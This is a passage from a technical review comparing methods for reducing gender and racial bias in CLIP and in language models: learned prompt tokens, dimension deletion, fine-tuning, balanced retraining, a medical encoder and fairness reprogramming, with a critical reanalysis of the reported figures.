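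After training on the adversarial loss alone, recall was 64.2%, which is 21.7 points below plain CLIP. By subtraction, adding the tokens accounts for 15.8 of those points and debiasing for 5.9. On CIFAR-100, the final score with the same tokens was 54.3%, and adding them accounts for 7.1 of the 12.2 points lost and debiasing for 5.1. Berg and colleagues take the test with untrained tokens as a sign that the loss is due to the tokens and "not due to the adversarial learning". That claim is too strong, because more than a quarter of the loss in recall and about two fifths of the loss on CIFAR-100 appeared only during adversarial training.

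The subtraction is only a rough guide, because the drop in recall from adding tokens depends on their values, which change during training. Tokens trained on the contrastive loss alone also started at 70.1% recall but finished at 90.6%, so training can undo all the damage from the padding vectors. The adversarial loss doesn't reward undoing it. Adversarial training could have left that damage in place and lowered recall by another 5.9 points, or repaired some of it while doing more harm of its own, and the final recall would be the same.

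Comparing two sets of trained tokens gives a better estimate of how much debiasing reduces feature quality. Both sets have the same number of parameters and learned from the same captions, but one was trained on the contrastive loss alone and the other against an adversary as well. Adding the adversary lowered MaxSkew from 0.247 to 0.113. It also lowered Flickr recall by 2.1 points, from 90.6% to 88.5%, and ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points, from 68.4% to 67.6%. Lowering MaxSkew further, to 0.073, may well reduce recall and accuracy more.

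### Is the loss avoidable?

Berg and colleagues conclude that joint training with the contrastive loss makes feature degradation "wholly mitigable". Their main evidence is Flickr recall, which rose from 85.9% in plain CLIP to 88.5% with the debiased tokens. But the contrastive loss used captioned photographs from the Flickr30K training set, and the recall test used other photographs from the same dataset. Training could therefore adjust the tokens' 1,024 numbers to suit the way Flickr30K's captions are written, while plain CLIP had no such training. Training the tokens this way without an adversary raised recall by 4.7 points, and the debiased tokens kept a little over half of that gain.

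ImageNet is a fairer check because neither loss used its images or labels. Accuracy there fell from 68.1% to 67.6%, a relative drop of about 1%. This small drop supports the more modest claim of "minimal degradation" in the paper's abstract.

The standard for a minimal loss of feature quality has changed over time. An earlier version of the paper, which did not yet use the contrastive loss, described tokens trained on the adversarial loss as reducing bias "without substantially degrading feature representations". In the published version, tokens trained this way reduce Flickr recall by 25% and ImageNet accuracy by 19%, and Berg and colleagues present the contrastive loss as the remedy. Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, one of the paper's authors, made a stronger claim in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writing that debiased models can perform later tasks "to the same level".

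ImageNet accuracy can miss damage done by these tokens, because most ImageNet categories are animals and objects, whereas the adversary acts on queries about people. The most likely damage is that CLIP gets worse at following queries in which gender matters, such as "a woman repairing a bicycle", and this would barely change ImageNet accuracy. Flickr recall is more informative because many captions in such datasets mention a man or a woman. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) had to rewrite captions like "A man with a red helmet on a small moped" to test gender-neutral search in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*. High recall on captions that mention gender suggests that the tokens trained on both losses leave that information mostly usable, but Berg and colleagues did not run the test restricted to gendered queries that would be needed to confirm this.

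### Deleting dimensions instead

Berg and colleagues compared their tokens with CLIP-clip, a method that Wang and colleagues had introduced a year earlier and that needs no gradient descent. It assumes that some of the numbers in an embedding carry more information about gender than others. For each dimension i, Wang and colleagues estimate the mutual information between its value Vᵢ and the gender label g of the image:

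I(Vᵢ; g) = KL( joint distribution of Vᵢ and g ‖ product of their separate distributions )

This is 0 if the value is independent of gender, and grows as the value becomes more useful for guessing gender. They rank the dimensions, delete the most informative ones from both image and text embeddings, and compute cosine similarity from the rest.

The method is crude in two ways. No dimension encodes only gender, so each deletion also removes other information. And because dimensions are ranked one at a time, the method can miss a pair that reveals gender only in combination.

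Wang and colleagues tested it on ordinary photographs, using captions with gendered words removed as queries. They measured bias as the number of men minus the number of women in the top ten images, divided by the total of both and averaged over all queries. Deleting 100 of about 500 dimensions lowered this measure on Flickr30K from 0.359 to 0.295, so men's share of the gendered images fell from about 68% to about 65%. Recall@5 fell from 89.1% to 85.4%. On MS-COCO, another set of captioned photographs, deleting 400 dimensions instead of 100 reduced Recall@5 from 75.2% to 25.4%.

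On FairFace, CLIP-clip did much better. Berg and colleagues tried three settings on the 512 dimensions of ViT-B/16:

| Dimensions deleted | MaxSkew@1000 | NDKL | Flickr Recall@5 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.122 | 0.038 | 82.6% | 67.4% |
| 112 | 0.073 | 0.023 | 78.5% | 64.6% |
| 256 | 0.056 | 0.023 | 63.7% | 55.8% |

Deleting 112 dimensions reduced the larger gender's share from 63% to 54%, while Wang and colleagues found that deleting a similar number reduced it from 68% to 65%. Several differences between the tests could explain this. FairFace is roughly balanced, while a collection of everyday photographs may contain more men, which no change to the embeddings can correct. Queries that favour women can also cancel out queries that favour men in the measure that Wang and colleagues used, but not in MaxSkew.

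Berg and colleagues plotted NDKL against ImageNet accuracy for CLIP-clip with different numbers of deleted dimensions, and for tokens trained with different values of λ, the weight of the contrastive loss. A high λ protects the features and leaves more bias, while a low λ does the reverse. They report that at λ = 0.05, the setting in the main results, the tokens had better feature quality than CLIP-clip for any number of deleted dimensions. (This can't include very small numbers, since deleting nothing leaves plain CLIP with its 68.1%.)

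The tokens have only a small advantage over CLIP-clip where the comparison is fair. Tokens trained on both losses and CLIP-clip with 22 dimensions deleted have almost the same MaxSkew (0.113 and 0.122) and NDKL (0.036 and 0.038), and the tokens lead by 0.2 points on ImageNet. They lead clearly in Flickr recall, 88.5% to 82.6%, but they were trained on Flickr captions and CLIP-clip was not. Contrastive training added 4.7 points on its own, and subtracting those as a crude correction reduces the tokens' lead from 5.9 points to 1.2.

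When λ is 0.0001 or less, the tokens are worse than CLIP-clip. They lie inside what Berg and colleagues call its Pareto frontier, the line formed by the settings whose accuracy cannot improve without more bias. ImageNet accuracy drops to about 55% because the contrastive term has almost no influence. At a λ of 0.0001, even a complete collapse of the caption embeddings in a batch of 256 would add only about 0.0006 to the tokens' loss, far less than defeating the adversary can subtract. Tokens trained without the contrastive term have the same MaxSkew as CLIP-clip with 112 dimensions deleted, 0.073, but their ImageNet accuracy is almost ten points lower.

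The token method needs another training run of about three hours for each new λ, while a user of CLIP-clip can change the number of deleted dimensions at once by dropping columns from the stored embeddings. CLIP-clip also removes some gender information from the image embeddings, which the tokens do not change. Berg and colleagues object that CLIP-clip "guarantees feature degradation". The degradation on ImageNet was 0.7 points with 22 dimensions deleted, but far larger at more aggressive settings. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* later also reported a significant loss of performance with CLIP-clip.

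### Other faces and other attributes

To find out whether the tokens work beyond FairFace, Berg and colleagues tested them on UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 cropped faces with different lighting and camera angles. They also trained tokens on UTKFace and tested those on FairFace. The changes are relative to plain CLIP:

| Tokens trained on | MaxSkew on FairFace | MaxSkew on UTKFace | NDKL on FairFace | NDKL on UTKFace |
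|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | −69% | −37% | −73% | +17% |
| UTKFace | −8% | −35% | +4% | −3% |

MaxSkew on FairFace fell by 69%, from 0.233 to 0.073. This matches the tokens trained on the adversarial loss alone, since MaxSkew fell by 52% with those trained on both losses. The transfer results therefore appear to come from the tokens that lost a quarter of CLIP's recall, and the version that Berg and colleagues recommend may transfer better or worse.

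The percentages for UTKFace are changes from a small baseline. Plain CLIP had a MaxSkew of only 0.034, equivalent to a split of about 52 to 48, and the FairFace tokens reduced it to about 0.021. A random ordering of a balanced collection would average about 0.025, so there was hardly any skew in the top 1,000 to remove. NDKL rose from 0.014 to about 0.016, which is also a small change, but it suggests that the order of the list became slightly less even. Berg and colleagues attribute the rise to a possible lack of variety in UTKFace's facial expressions.

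They suggest that the tokens trained on UTKFace reduced bias so little on FairFace because the FairFace training set is about four times as large. The low baseline bias on UTKFace could also explain the result. If CLIP's scores on UTKFace contain little information about gender, the adversary has little to learn, and the tokens get a weak signal about what to correct.

Tokens trained against a gender adversary reduced racial bias on FairFace. MaxSkew for race fell by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.332, and NDKL fell by 45%. The share of the most over-represented group fell from roughly 25% to 20%, compared with about 14% under an even split among FairFace's seven racial groups.

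Berg and colleagues find it encouraging that debiasing for gender also reduces racial bias, though they call for more research. A less encouraging explanation is that the tokens make CLIP's queries vaguer, which moves the ranking of faces closer to random and reduces bias for every attribute, including those nobody trained against. This probably happened to some extent, because the tokens in this test had lost a quarter of their Flickr recall. Gender and race may also overlap in CLIP's embeddings, so that correcting for one partly corrects for the other. Measuring racial bias with the tokens trained on both losses would help separate these explanations, because those tokens kept most of their feature quality.

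They also write that CLIP's racial bias is more than twice its gender bias, based on a MaxSkew of 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender. But MaxSkew has a higher maximum with seven racial groups than with two gender groups. As a fraction of the maximum, it is 28% for race and 34% for gender. Dividing by the maximum isn't a perfect correction either, but it reverses which bias looks larger.

### Faces classified as criminals or animals

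A search can be balanced by gender while the same model does worse harm in classification. OpenAI's audit of the model, *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), tested for this by offering it 21 labels for each FairFace face. Fourteen combined a race with a gender, three related to crime and four were non-human. In the version that Berg and colleagues ran, the crime-related labels were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and the non-human ones were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". These are the percentages of faces that CLIP placed in the harmful categories, before and after adding tokens trained on gender:

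| Group | Crime-related, plain CLIP | Crime-related, with tokens | Non-human, plain CLIP | Non-human, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| White | 26.9 | 14.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Indian | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Latino | 4.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 8.8 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| East Asian | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

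The rate of crime-related labels fell in every group. Berg and colleagues say that it fell "by half or more" wherever it had been above 1%, but it fell by slightly less than half for Black, White and Middle Eastern faces. White faces received a crime-related label about 50 times as often as East Asian faces, both before and after debiasing. "Criminal" was one of the ten adjectives used in training, so this is partly a test of something the tokens were directly optimised for.

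Non-human labels became more common for four groups, and the rate quadrupled for Black and White faces. Berg and colleagues describe the increase as marginal because all the rates stay below 1%. That may understate it, since labeling a photograph of a Black person "gorilla" repeats a racist insult. An increase from 0.2% to 0.8% would also mean 6,000 more non-human labels per million such photographs. No training query mentioned animals, so the adversarial loss did nothing to discourage these labels.

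The test's results depend heavily on its setup. *Evaluating CLIP* reported non-human labels for 14.4% of Black faces and crime-related labels for 16.4%, while Berg and colleagues measured 0.2% and 3.0% in plain ViT-B/16. They note that the earlier audit gives few details and may not have used the template "a photo of a {}". That audit also found that adding the single label "child" drastically reduced harmful labels for people under 20, because it gave the model a better-fitting option. If a template or one extra label can change the rates this much, two extra tokens might also change them without any debiasing. Berg and colleagues didn't run the test with untrained tokens, which would have shown how much of the change comes from training.

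### Binary labels, faces and missing combinations

Berg and colleagues list several limits. They call the assumption of binary gender harmful and hope that later work will remove it. They tested only photographs of faces, although bias in image search also concerns objects, customs and places. A tightly cropped face has no kitchen or building site in the background, so the results give little evidence about queries like "a person is cooking", for which Wang and colleagues found only two images of women among CLIP's top ten. Berg and colleagues measured how groups are represented in results but did not test whether biased results lead to unfair decisions, for instance by recruiters.

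They did not study combinations of attributes either, and give the available labels as the reason. They expect their method to work about as well for combinations, but offer no evidence. FairFace labels every face by race, gender and age, so they could have run at least a first test. Combinations matter because a list can be balanced on each attribute separately and still leave out whole groups. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and a search returns 500 White men and 500 Black women. MaxSkew is 0 for both gender and race, even though the results contain no Black men and no White women. Measured over the four combinations, MaxSkew is ln(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.693.

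## Training the weights instead: fine-tuning and retraining

Berg and colleagues also applied their adversarial loss to CLIP's own weights, in three runs that each trained a different part of the model. Gender bias rose in all three and feature quality fell, in one case almost to nothing. But these runs used the adversarial loss alone and with little tuning, and researchers who trained weights with other losses got much better results.

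### The adversarial loss on CLIP's weights

The smallest run trained the projection layer, a matrix at the end of an encoder that maps its output into the space shared by images and texts. Another trained the text encoder, and a run called "full finetuning" trained layers of both encoders. The tokens in this comparison also had only the adversarial loss:

| Part trained | MaxSkew@1000 | Larger gender's share of the top 1,000 | NDKL | Flickr Recall@5 | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
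|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.233 | 63% | 0.103 | 86.1% | 66.5% |
| Two learned tokens | 0.073 | 54% | 0.021 | 64.2% | 54.3% |
| Projection layer | 0.642 | 95% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 40.6% |
| Text encoder | 0.691 | 99.8% | 0.688 | 67.8% | 43.4% |
| "Full finetuning" | 0.688 | 99.5% | 0.664 | 18.6% | 6.6% |

After training on the text encoder, MaxSkew was almost at its two-gender maximum of 0.693, and the top 1,000 faces included about 998 of one gender. Because 0.691 is an average over all the test queries, there is no room for balanced exceptions. Almost every query, from "good" to "criminal", must have returned faces of a single gender. MaxSkew doesn't show which gender it was, or whether it was the same one each time. (The NDKL values point the same way. If the ranking covered a whole balanced collection, NDKL could not rise above about 0.44, since the other gender has to appear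 eventually, so Berg and colleagues seem to have computed it on the top of the list only.)

Berg and colleagues comment on the lost quality but not on the rise in bias. The rise can't be the result of all the scores becoming identical, because the ranking would then be close to random and MaxSkew close to 0. After these runs, CLIP's scores contained more information about gender than before.

A likely explanation, inferred from the numbers, is that the encoder overshoots into the opposite bias. A turn of ten batches changes each trained parameter only slightly, but each coordinate of the encoder's output sums hundreds of products, so small changes in the same direction add up. A model with more trainable weights can therefore change its output much more in one turn, before the adversary can correct its rule.

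A sign error like the one in the printed objective would produce similar numbers. But the tokens in the same comparison did reduce bias, so a sign error is less likely unless it affected only some of the runs. Berg and colleagues don't report the adversary's loss at the end of training, which would help settle the question because it should be near 0 after a sign error and could be far above 0.69 during an overshoot.

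### Limits of the comparison

None of these runs included the contrastive loss, which had prevented most of the damage when Berg and colleagues trained tokens. They did not report training the weights on both losses, although the weights' useful features originally came from training with the contrastive loss.

The name "full finetuning" is also misleading, because the comparison does not include a fully fine-tuned model. According to the paper's appendix, Berg and colleagues trained at most the last three layers of each encoder and the two projections, about 25% of the model's parameters. They did not train the rest because they expected a large loss of quality and it would need much more memory.

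They used the same learning rate for whichever part of CLIP they trained, and did little tuning because of the cost. A rate that suits two tokens may be far too high for millions of weights. The early-stopping rule should have ended a run once accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell below about 33%, but the "full finetuning" run finished at 6.6%. Either accuracy fell that far between two checks or the rule did not apply to that run.

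In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared debiasing methods, including an adversarial method and one that retrains only the last layer, on seven image datasets. Most did not significantly outperform ordinary training with well-chosen settings. The choice of optimizer and learning rate clearly affected both accuracy and the gaps between groups, while model depth and batch size mattered less. Tan and colleagues warn that fixing such settings across methods, as happened here, can make a comparison unfair.

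The runs show that, at these settings, an engineer who uses only the adversarial loss should train tokens and leave the weights unchanged. They give little evidence of how well weight training can work when something protects the features.

### Learned vectors against full training in language models

Two studies of language models make that comparison with a gentler loss and no adversary. Both continue the model's ordinary training, predicting words in running text, on Wikipedia sentences in which the researchers have swapped the gendered words. They pair "He is a doctor" with "She is a doctor", for example, so that the profession occurs equally often with each pronoun.

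Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, started from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words. In one version, they trained all of its roughly 110 million weights on the swapped text. In the other, they froze the model and learned new input vectors for 303 professions, about 232,000 numbers. They call these vectors prompts, but each one replaces the vector of a word such as "nurse", whereas a learnable prompt token would be added alongside it.

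They tested the models on Winogender, a set of sentences in which the model has to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, one of them named by profession. To measure quality they used GLUE, a collection of language tasks:

| Version of RoBERTa | Winogender accuracy | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.9% | 86.5 |
| All weights, 20,000 steps | 51.6% | 82.7 |
| All weights, 100,000 steps | 57.3% | 80.2 |
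| New profession vectors, 20,000 steps | 64.3% | 85.9 |
| New profession vectors, 100,000 steps | 64.5% | 83.3 |

The frozen model did better on both measures. After 20,000 steps, it had made nearly all its gains on Winogender and lost 0.6 points on GLUE. The remaining 80,000 steps mostly lowered quality. Training all the weights took longer to help and caused more catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns from new data. The losses varied by test. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 64.1 to 38.9 with all weights trained and to 50.5 with the frozen model and its new vectors.

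Much of the forgetting came from the narrow selection of text. The new text was 6.1 gigabytes, compared with 160 for RoBERTa's original training, and all of it mentioned professions. When Fatemi and colleagues trained all the weights on the same sentences without swapping any gendered words, GLUE still fell to 81.4. The selection therefore accounts for about 5.1 of the 6.3 points lost, and the swapping for the other 1.2. A preliminary experiment with BERT, an older model of the same kind, supports this. In that experiment, the new text was almost half the size of the original training data and the training was much shorter, and training all the weights lowered GLUE by only 0.7 points.

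Freezing the rest of the model seems to account for most of the improvement from Fatemi and colleagues' method. When they added the same randomly initialized profession vectors but also trained all the other weights, Winogender accuracy reached only 58.6%, and GLUE fell to 80.4. They suggest that their method removes bias quickly because the random starting values erase the old associations, but random initialization was apparently not enough on its own.

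Winogender measures bias indirectly. Guessing between two candidates scores about 50%, so RoBERTa's 50.9% shows that it was barely solving the task, and part of the later gain may reflect better pronoun resolution rather than less bias. A more direct test on BERT compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "___ is a registered nurse". The average gap over the 303 professions was 0.44 in the original model, 0.16 after training all the weights and 0.13 with the new vectors, so the two methods were nearly equal on this measure.

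Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested learned tokens in the usual sense. They placed 16 vectors in front of the input, or in front of the keys and values at every layer, and compared both designs with full fine-tuning. They also tried adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model. Their main measure of bias, CrowS-Pairs, is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, so 50 is ideal. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and lower is better. These are the results for gender in BERT and in GPT-2, which predicts the next word:

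| Method | Trainable numbers | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, perplexity | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 57.3 | 5.2 | 56.9 | 29.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 110 or 124 million | 56.1 | 5.5 | 55.9 | 81.8 |
| Vectors at every layer | 294,912 | 53.6 | 4.4 | 54.7 | 31.4 |
| Vectors at the input only | 12,288 | 57.6 | 4.6 | 54.1 | 30.6 |
| Adapters | 304,320 | 51.7 | 4.9 | 52.3 | 35.3 |

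Full fine-tuning barely changed this measure and nearly tripled GPT-2's perplexity. But the methods ranked differently on StereoSet, another set of stereotyped sentences. There, full fine-tuning lowered BERT's score from 60.3 to 56.4, which was better than either kind of learned vector and close to the adapters' 56.0. Adapters came first among the trained methods on both tests and in both models. Like a token, they keep the original weights frozen, but they also add new computation between the layers, which a token can't. That fits the limits Petrov and colleagues derived for prefixes.

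Debiasing can reduce a model's factual recall even when its original weights are frozen. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested debiased versions of BERT on completing factual statements and counted how often the right answer was among the ten most probable. On a set of facts about people, the rate fell from 28.7% to 21.4% after full fine-tuning, and to between 22.0% and 23.2% with the three frozen methods. The frozen methods left the weights that store the facts unchanged, but the added vectors or layers altered the output enough to push some right answers out of the top ten. Losses were smaller on other sets of facts, and GPT-2 often improved, probably because it had been trained on more of Wikipedia. These figures come from single runs.

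The frozen methods also worked less well for teaching the model a new task. When Xie and Lukasiewicz trained the original BERT to resolve ambiguous pronouns, full fine-tuning reached an average score of 69.5 on the harder sentences, compared with 66.3 for adapters and 55.0 for the 16 input vectors. This matters for debiasing if a fairer output requires a skill that the model doesn't already have.

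For race and religion, no kind of training worked reliably. Training 384 vectors at the input raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 62.9 to 83.1, which means much more stereotyping, and full fine-tuning raised it to 65.3. In GPT-2, full fine-tuning lowered the same score to 54.9, which was better than the 58.3 with learned vectors. The test has only 105 pairs about religion, so individual results are not very reliable. Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect that the problem lies in the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more ambiguous words than the list for gender.

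Freezing the model saved a modest amount of time and memory. Full fine-tuning of BERT took about six hours and 19 gigabytes of memory, compared with four to five hours and 12 to 17 gigabytes for the frozen methods. For GPT-2, full fine-tuning took seven hours instead of five. Modest savings are expected if gradients still have to pass back through the whole frozen network.

Both studies show that training all of a model's weights doesn't always have the result it had in CLIP. When the loss continued the original training, full fine-tuning reduced bias somewhat, and the damage to quality ranged from slight to serious. The learned vectors usually preserved more quality. Neither study used an adversary or an image encoder, so they can't show how CLIP's weights would respond to an adversarial loss with better protection.

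### Retraining on balanced data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how much careful data curation achieves when it begins at the start of training. They trained more than 150 CLIP models from random weights, with and without balancing the data. Most of the models used a billion image-text pairs from Google's WebLI collection.

They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, as when a model rates "man" as more likely than "woman" for photographs that contain no people. Association bias is a link between a group and something else, such as an occupation. Their algorithm gives every training pair a weight q between 0 and 1 and then keeps the pair with that probability. For one group and one occupation, let s be 1 if the pair shows a member of the group and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 if it shows the occupation, and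 let π be the desired share of the group. The weights should satisfy

E[ q · (s − π) ] ≈ 0 and E[ q · (s − π) · y ] ≈ 0

The first condition makes the group's share of all the retained data equal to π, and the second does the same among the pairs that show the occupation. For example, if a collection has 80 male and 20 female pilots and π is 0.5, a weight of 0.25 for the men and 1 for the women leaves about 20 of each. The algorithm satisfies many such conditions at once, and in these experiments it discarded about 10% of the pairs.

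Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. However, a model might still link pilots to men through cockpits and other machines, even when the data contain equal numbers of male and female pilots. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore made a second version of the data, in which they also removed the link between gender and a list of such objects, including briefcases, tools and helmets. This helped reduce representation bias but made balancing less effective against association bias, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the added conditions at once.

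They switched some models from one version of the data to the other partway through training to find out whether balanced data must come at the start. Representation bias depended on which version came last, even if that version made up only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, early or late. A short round of fine-tuning can therefore correct a general preference for men but will do less to weaken the links between men and particular jobs. The skew in searches for "a smart person" is also an association, between gender and an adjective. Berg and colleagues' tokens reduced it within three epochs, but they were trained with a loss that targeted it directly, while balanced data affect it only through ordinary training.

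The retrained models could still recognise gender. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had them label photographs "man" or "woman" and found no significant difference between balanced and unbalanced training. Searches that specify a gender therefore still work, which is an advantage over methods that make an encoder's output uninformative about gender.

On average, balancing improved image classification and made retrieval worse, because the algorithm removed about a quarter of the objects that a detector had labelled "adult". ImageNet contains few people, so a model trained on relatively more animals and objects does better there. Retrieval got worse because about 40% of the captions in the COCO test mention people. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reproduced both effects by discarding random pairs that involved people, without balancing the data. Replacing words such as "female" and "she" with neutral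 ones, so that the algorithm removed fewer pairs, largely avoided the change in quality.

The drop in retrieval quality also disappeared in a larger test with SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different loss function. A filter had removed images with poorly matching captions from the data, and training covered ten billion pairs. Balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and the share of COCO photographs with a correct caption in the top five from 86.0% to 87.1%. Because the loss function, the filter and the length of training all changed at once, it is unclear which of them helped.

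SigLIP still showed considerable bias after balancing. The researchers measured the gap between how often the model picked a man and how often it picked a woman when choosing which of two people had a given job. For the worst occupation, this gap fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace and from 28.4 to 20.5 on everyday photographs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is useful but insufficient, and that developers should combine it with other methods during or after training. Similarly, on census records, balancing roughly halved the gap in predicted income between men and women, from 18.6 to 9.1 points, while adding a fairness constraint to training reduced it to 1.0.

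### An adversary and trainable encoders in a medical model

In *FairEnc*, published in May 2026, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu come closer to the experiment that Berg and colleagues left out. They trained both encoders of CLIP ViT-B/16 to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. They used an adversary, but combined it with losses that protect or shape the features. The training data came from a public set of 10,000 retinal scans with clinical notes and labels for race, gender, ethnicity and language.

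Some of the notes open with phrases like "28-year-old white, non-Hispanic female", so matching scans to notes trains the image encoder to detect demographics. Elhabebe and colleagues had a language model rewrite each note once without these details and five times with random ones. A contrastive loss then pulled the embeddings of each note's versions together, which trains the text encoder to ignore the details that vary.

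On the image side, Elhabebe and colleagues trained an adversary with four outputs to predict the four attributes from the image embedding, whereas Berg and colleagues' adversary received only similarity scores. A second term reduced the mutual information between embeddings and attributes. Mutual information is hard to compute for long vectors, so they learned a dictionary of 64 typical vectors, described each embedding by its closeness to them, and estimated the mutual information from those 64 numbers. They kept the usual contrastive loss between scans and notes throughout training.

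The table compares the result with their CLIP baseline. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The gaps are the differences between groups in how often the model predicts glaucoma, in percentage points:

| Test | CLIP | FairEnc |
|---|---|---|
| Public scans, zero-shot: AUC | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gap by race | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Gap by gender | 3.5 | 2.1 |
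| Gap by ethnicity | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Gap by language | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Photographs from Egypt, new classifier on top: AUC | 75.1 | 71.7 |
| Gap by gender | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Gap by age | 4.2 | 1.9 |

On the public scans, accuracy improved and three of the four gaps narrowed. The ethnicity gap widened, and so did the difference in error rates between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients. Many of these changes are no larger than the variation across the three training runs, though the improvement for race is the clearest exception. Unlike in Berg and colleagues' runs, adversarial training of the weights didn't destroy the model.

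The adversary's contribution is less clear, but it seems to help a little in combination with the other two debiasing terms and not at all alone. Averaged over the four attributes, the gap was 7.1 points in the CLIP baseline and 5.1 in the full method. With the adversary as the only debiasing term, it was 8.6, slightly worse than the baseline, and AUC varied widely between runs. With only the other two terms, the gap was 6.4 and AUC was 73.9, almost the same as in the full method.

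The result also depends heavily on the weight of the adversarial loss. Elhabebe and colleagues used a weight of 1. They also tried 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10, which all gave average gaps of 7.9 to 9.7 points, larger than the CLIP baseline's. A real effect would normally fade gradually as the weight moves away from its best value. Such a sharp optimum suggests that chance played a large part in the result, and that a hospital with different scans would have to search for a good weight again.

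The Egyptian photographs test this directly, because they come from 656 patients and a different kind of camera, and were not in the training data. The gaps in predictions roughly halved, even for age, which was not one of the adversary's targets. But AUC fell in every gender and age group, and for patients aged 30 to 60 it dropped from 71.0 to 66.6. Tan and colleagues use a standard called "fairness without harm", under which no group may do worse than it would with an ordinary model. Judged by AUC, FairEnc fails that standard on the Egyptian photographs.

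### What each approach costs

Unlike prompt tokens added to text queries, FairEnc and balanced retraining change the image embeddings, so they may also reduce bias in a classifier that works directly from a scan. However, a search engine would have to recompute the embeddings for its whole collection.

An engineer can undo a change to the weights by keeping a copy of the original model, but if only some queries need debiasing, both versions have to run side by side. With tokens, a single copy of CLIP can serve both kinds of query, because the software can add the tokens only when a query needs debiasing.

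| Approach | Cost of one run | Data needed | How to undo it | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens in CLIP, both losses (Berg and colleagues) | About 3 hours on one GPU | Faces with gender labels, captioned photographs | Leave out the tokens | ImageNet accuracy down 0.5 points |
| Learned vectors in BERT or GPT-2 (Xie and Lukasiewicz) | 4 to 5 hours on one GPU | Text with swapped gender words | Leave out the vectors | Perplexity lower in BERT, slightly higher in GPT-2 |
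| All weights of BERT or GPT-2 (Xie and Lukasiewicz) | 6 to 7 hours on one GPU | The same text | Restore the original model | Perplexity up 7% in BERT, 176% in GPT-2 |
| Both encoders of a medical CLIP (Elhabebe and colleagues) | 30 epochs on one GPU | Scans with notes and four demographic labels, rewritten notes | Restore the original model and its stored embeddings | AUC up 5.6 points on the public scans, down 3.5 in Egypt |
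| CLIP retrained on balanced data (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues) | 1.3 days on 64 TPU chips | A billion image-text pairs, with gender and occupation inferred by software | Return to an older model, if one exists | Classification better, retrieval worse; both better in SigLIP |

The retraining run used about 2,000 chip-hours. The chips differ from those in the other studies, so the comparison with three GPU-hours is only approximate, but the gap is large enough to rule out retraining for many users.

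## One learned trigger for a frozen classifier

Berg and colleagues' tokens change the order of a list, but many networks classify each input instead, for example by deciding whether a comment is toxic. A company that uses such a classifier may be unable to retrain it. In *Fairness Reprogramming* (2022), Guanhua Zhang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and add the same learned pattern, called the fairness trigger, to every input. The trigger removed most of the measured bias on online comments and lowered accuracy by about half a point, but it worked much less well on photographs of faces.

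The method adapts model reprogramming, which gives a frozen network a new task by altering its inputs and often by interpreting its outputs differently, but here the task stays the same.

### One pattern for every input

For text, the trigger is five learnable tokens, which are vectors fed into BERT along with the comment's word vectors. A stricter version uses only real words. For images, the trigger is either a frame of learned pixels around the photograph or a square patch of such pixels.

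Write f for the frozen classifier, x + δ for an input with the trigger δ attached, y for the true label and z for the group. Training is the usual adversarial game, written here as one expression for the trigger and the adversary d:

min over δ, max over d: L_task( f(x + δ), y ) − λ · L_adv( d(…), z )

λ is the weight of the debiasing. L_task is the cross-entropy of the classifier's prediction, so the engineer needs both task labels and group labels.

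The dots stand for the adversary's inputs, which determine the fairness criterion as they do in Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's method:

demographic parity: d( f(x + δ) )

equalized odds: d( f(x + δ), y )

Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs where far more women than men are blond. The parity adversary can predict "woman" whenever the classifier outputs "blond", so the trigger is penalised even when the classifier is correct. The output helps the equalized odds adversary only if it differs between men and women with the same hair colour, for example if the classifier is less confident about blond men than about blond women.

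### How a constant can hide a group

According to Guanhua Zhang and colleagues, a trigger that is the same for everyone can hide a person's group by acting as false evidence, even though it contains no information about any individual. In their model, the classifier estimates the probability of each label from features such as hair colour, and the probability of each group from features such as face shape. It then combines the two, and the group probabilities introduce the bias. A trigger that looks like very strong evidence for one group pushes that group's probability close to 1 for every input, so the real evidence can change it only slightly.

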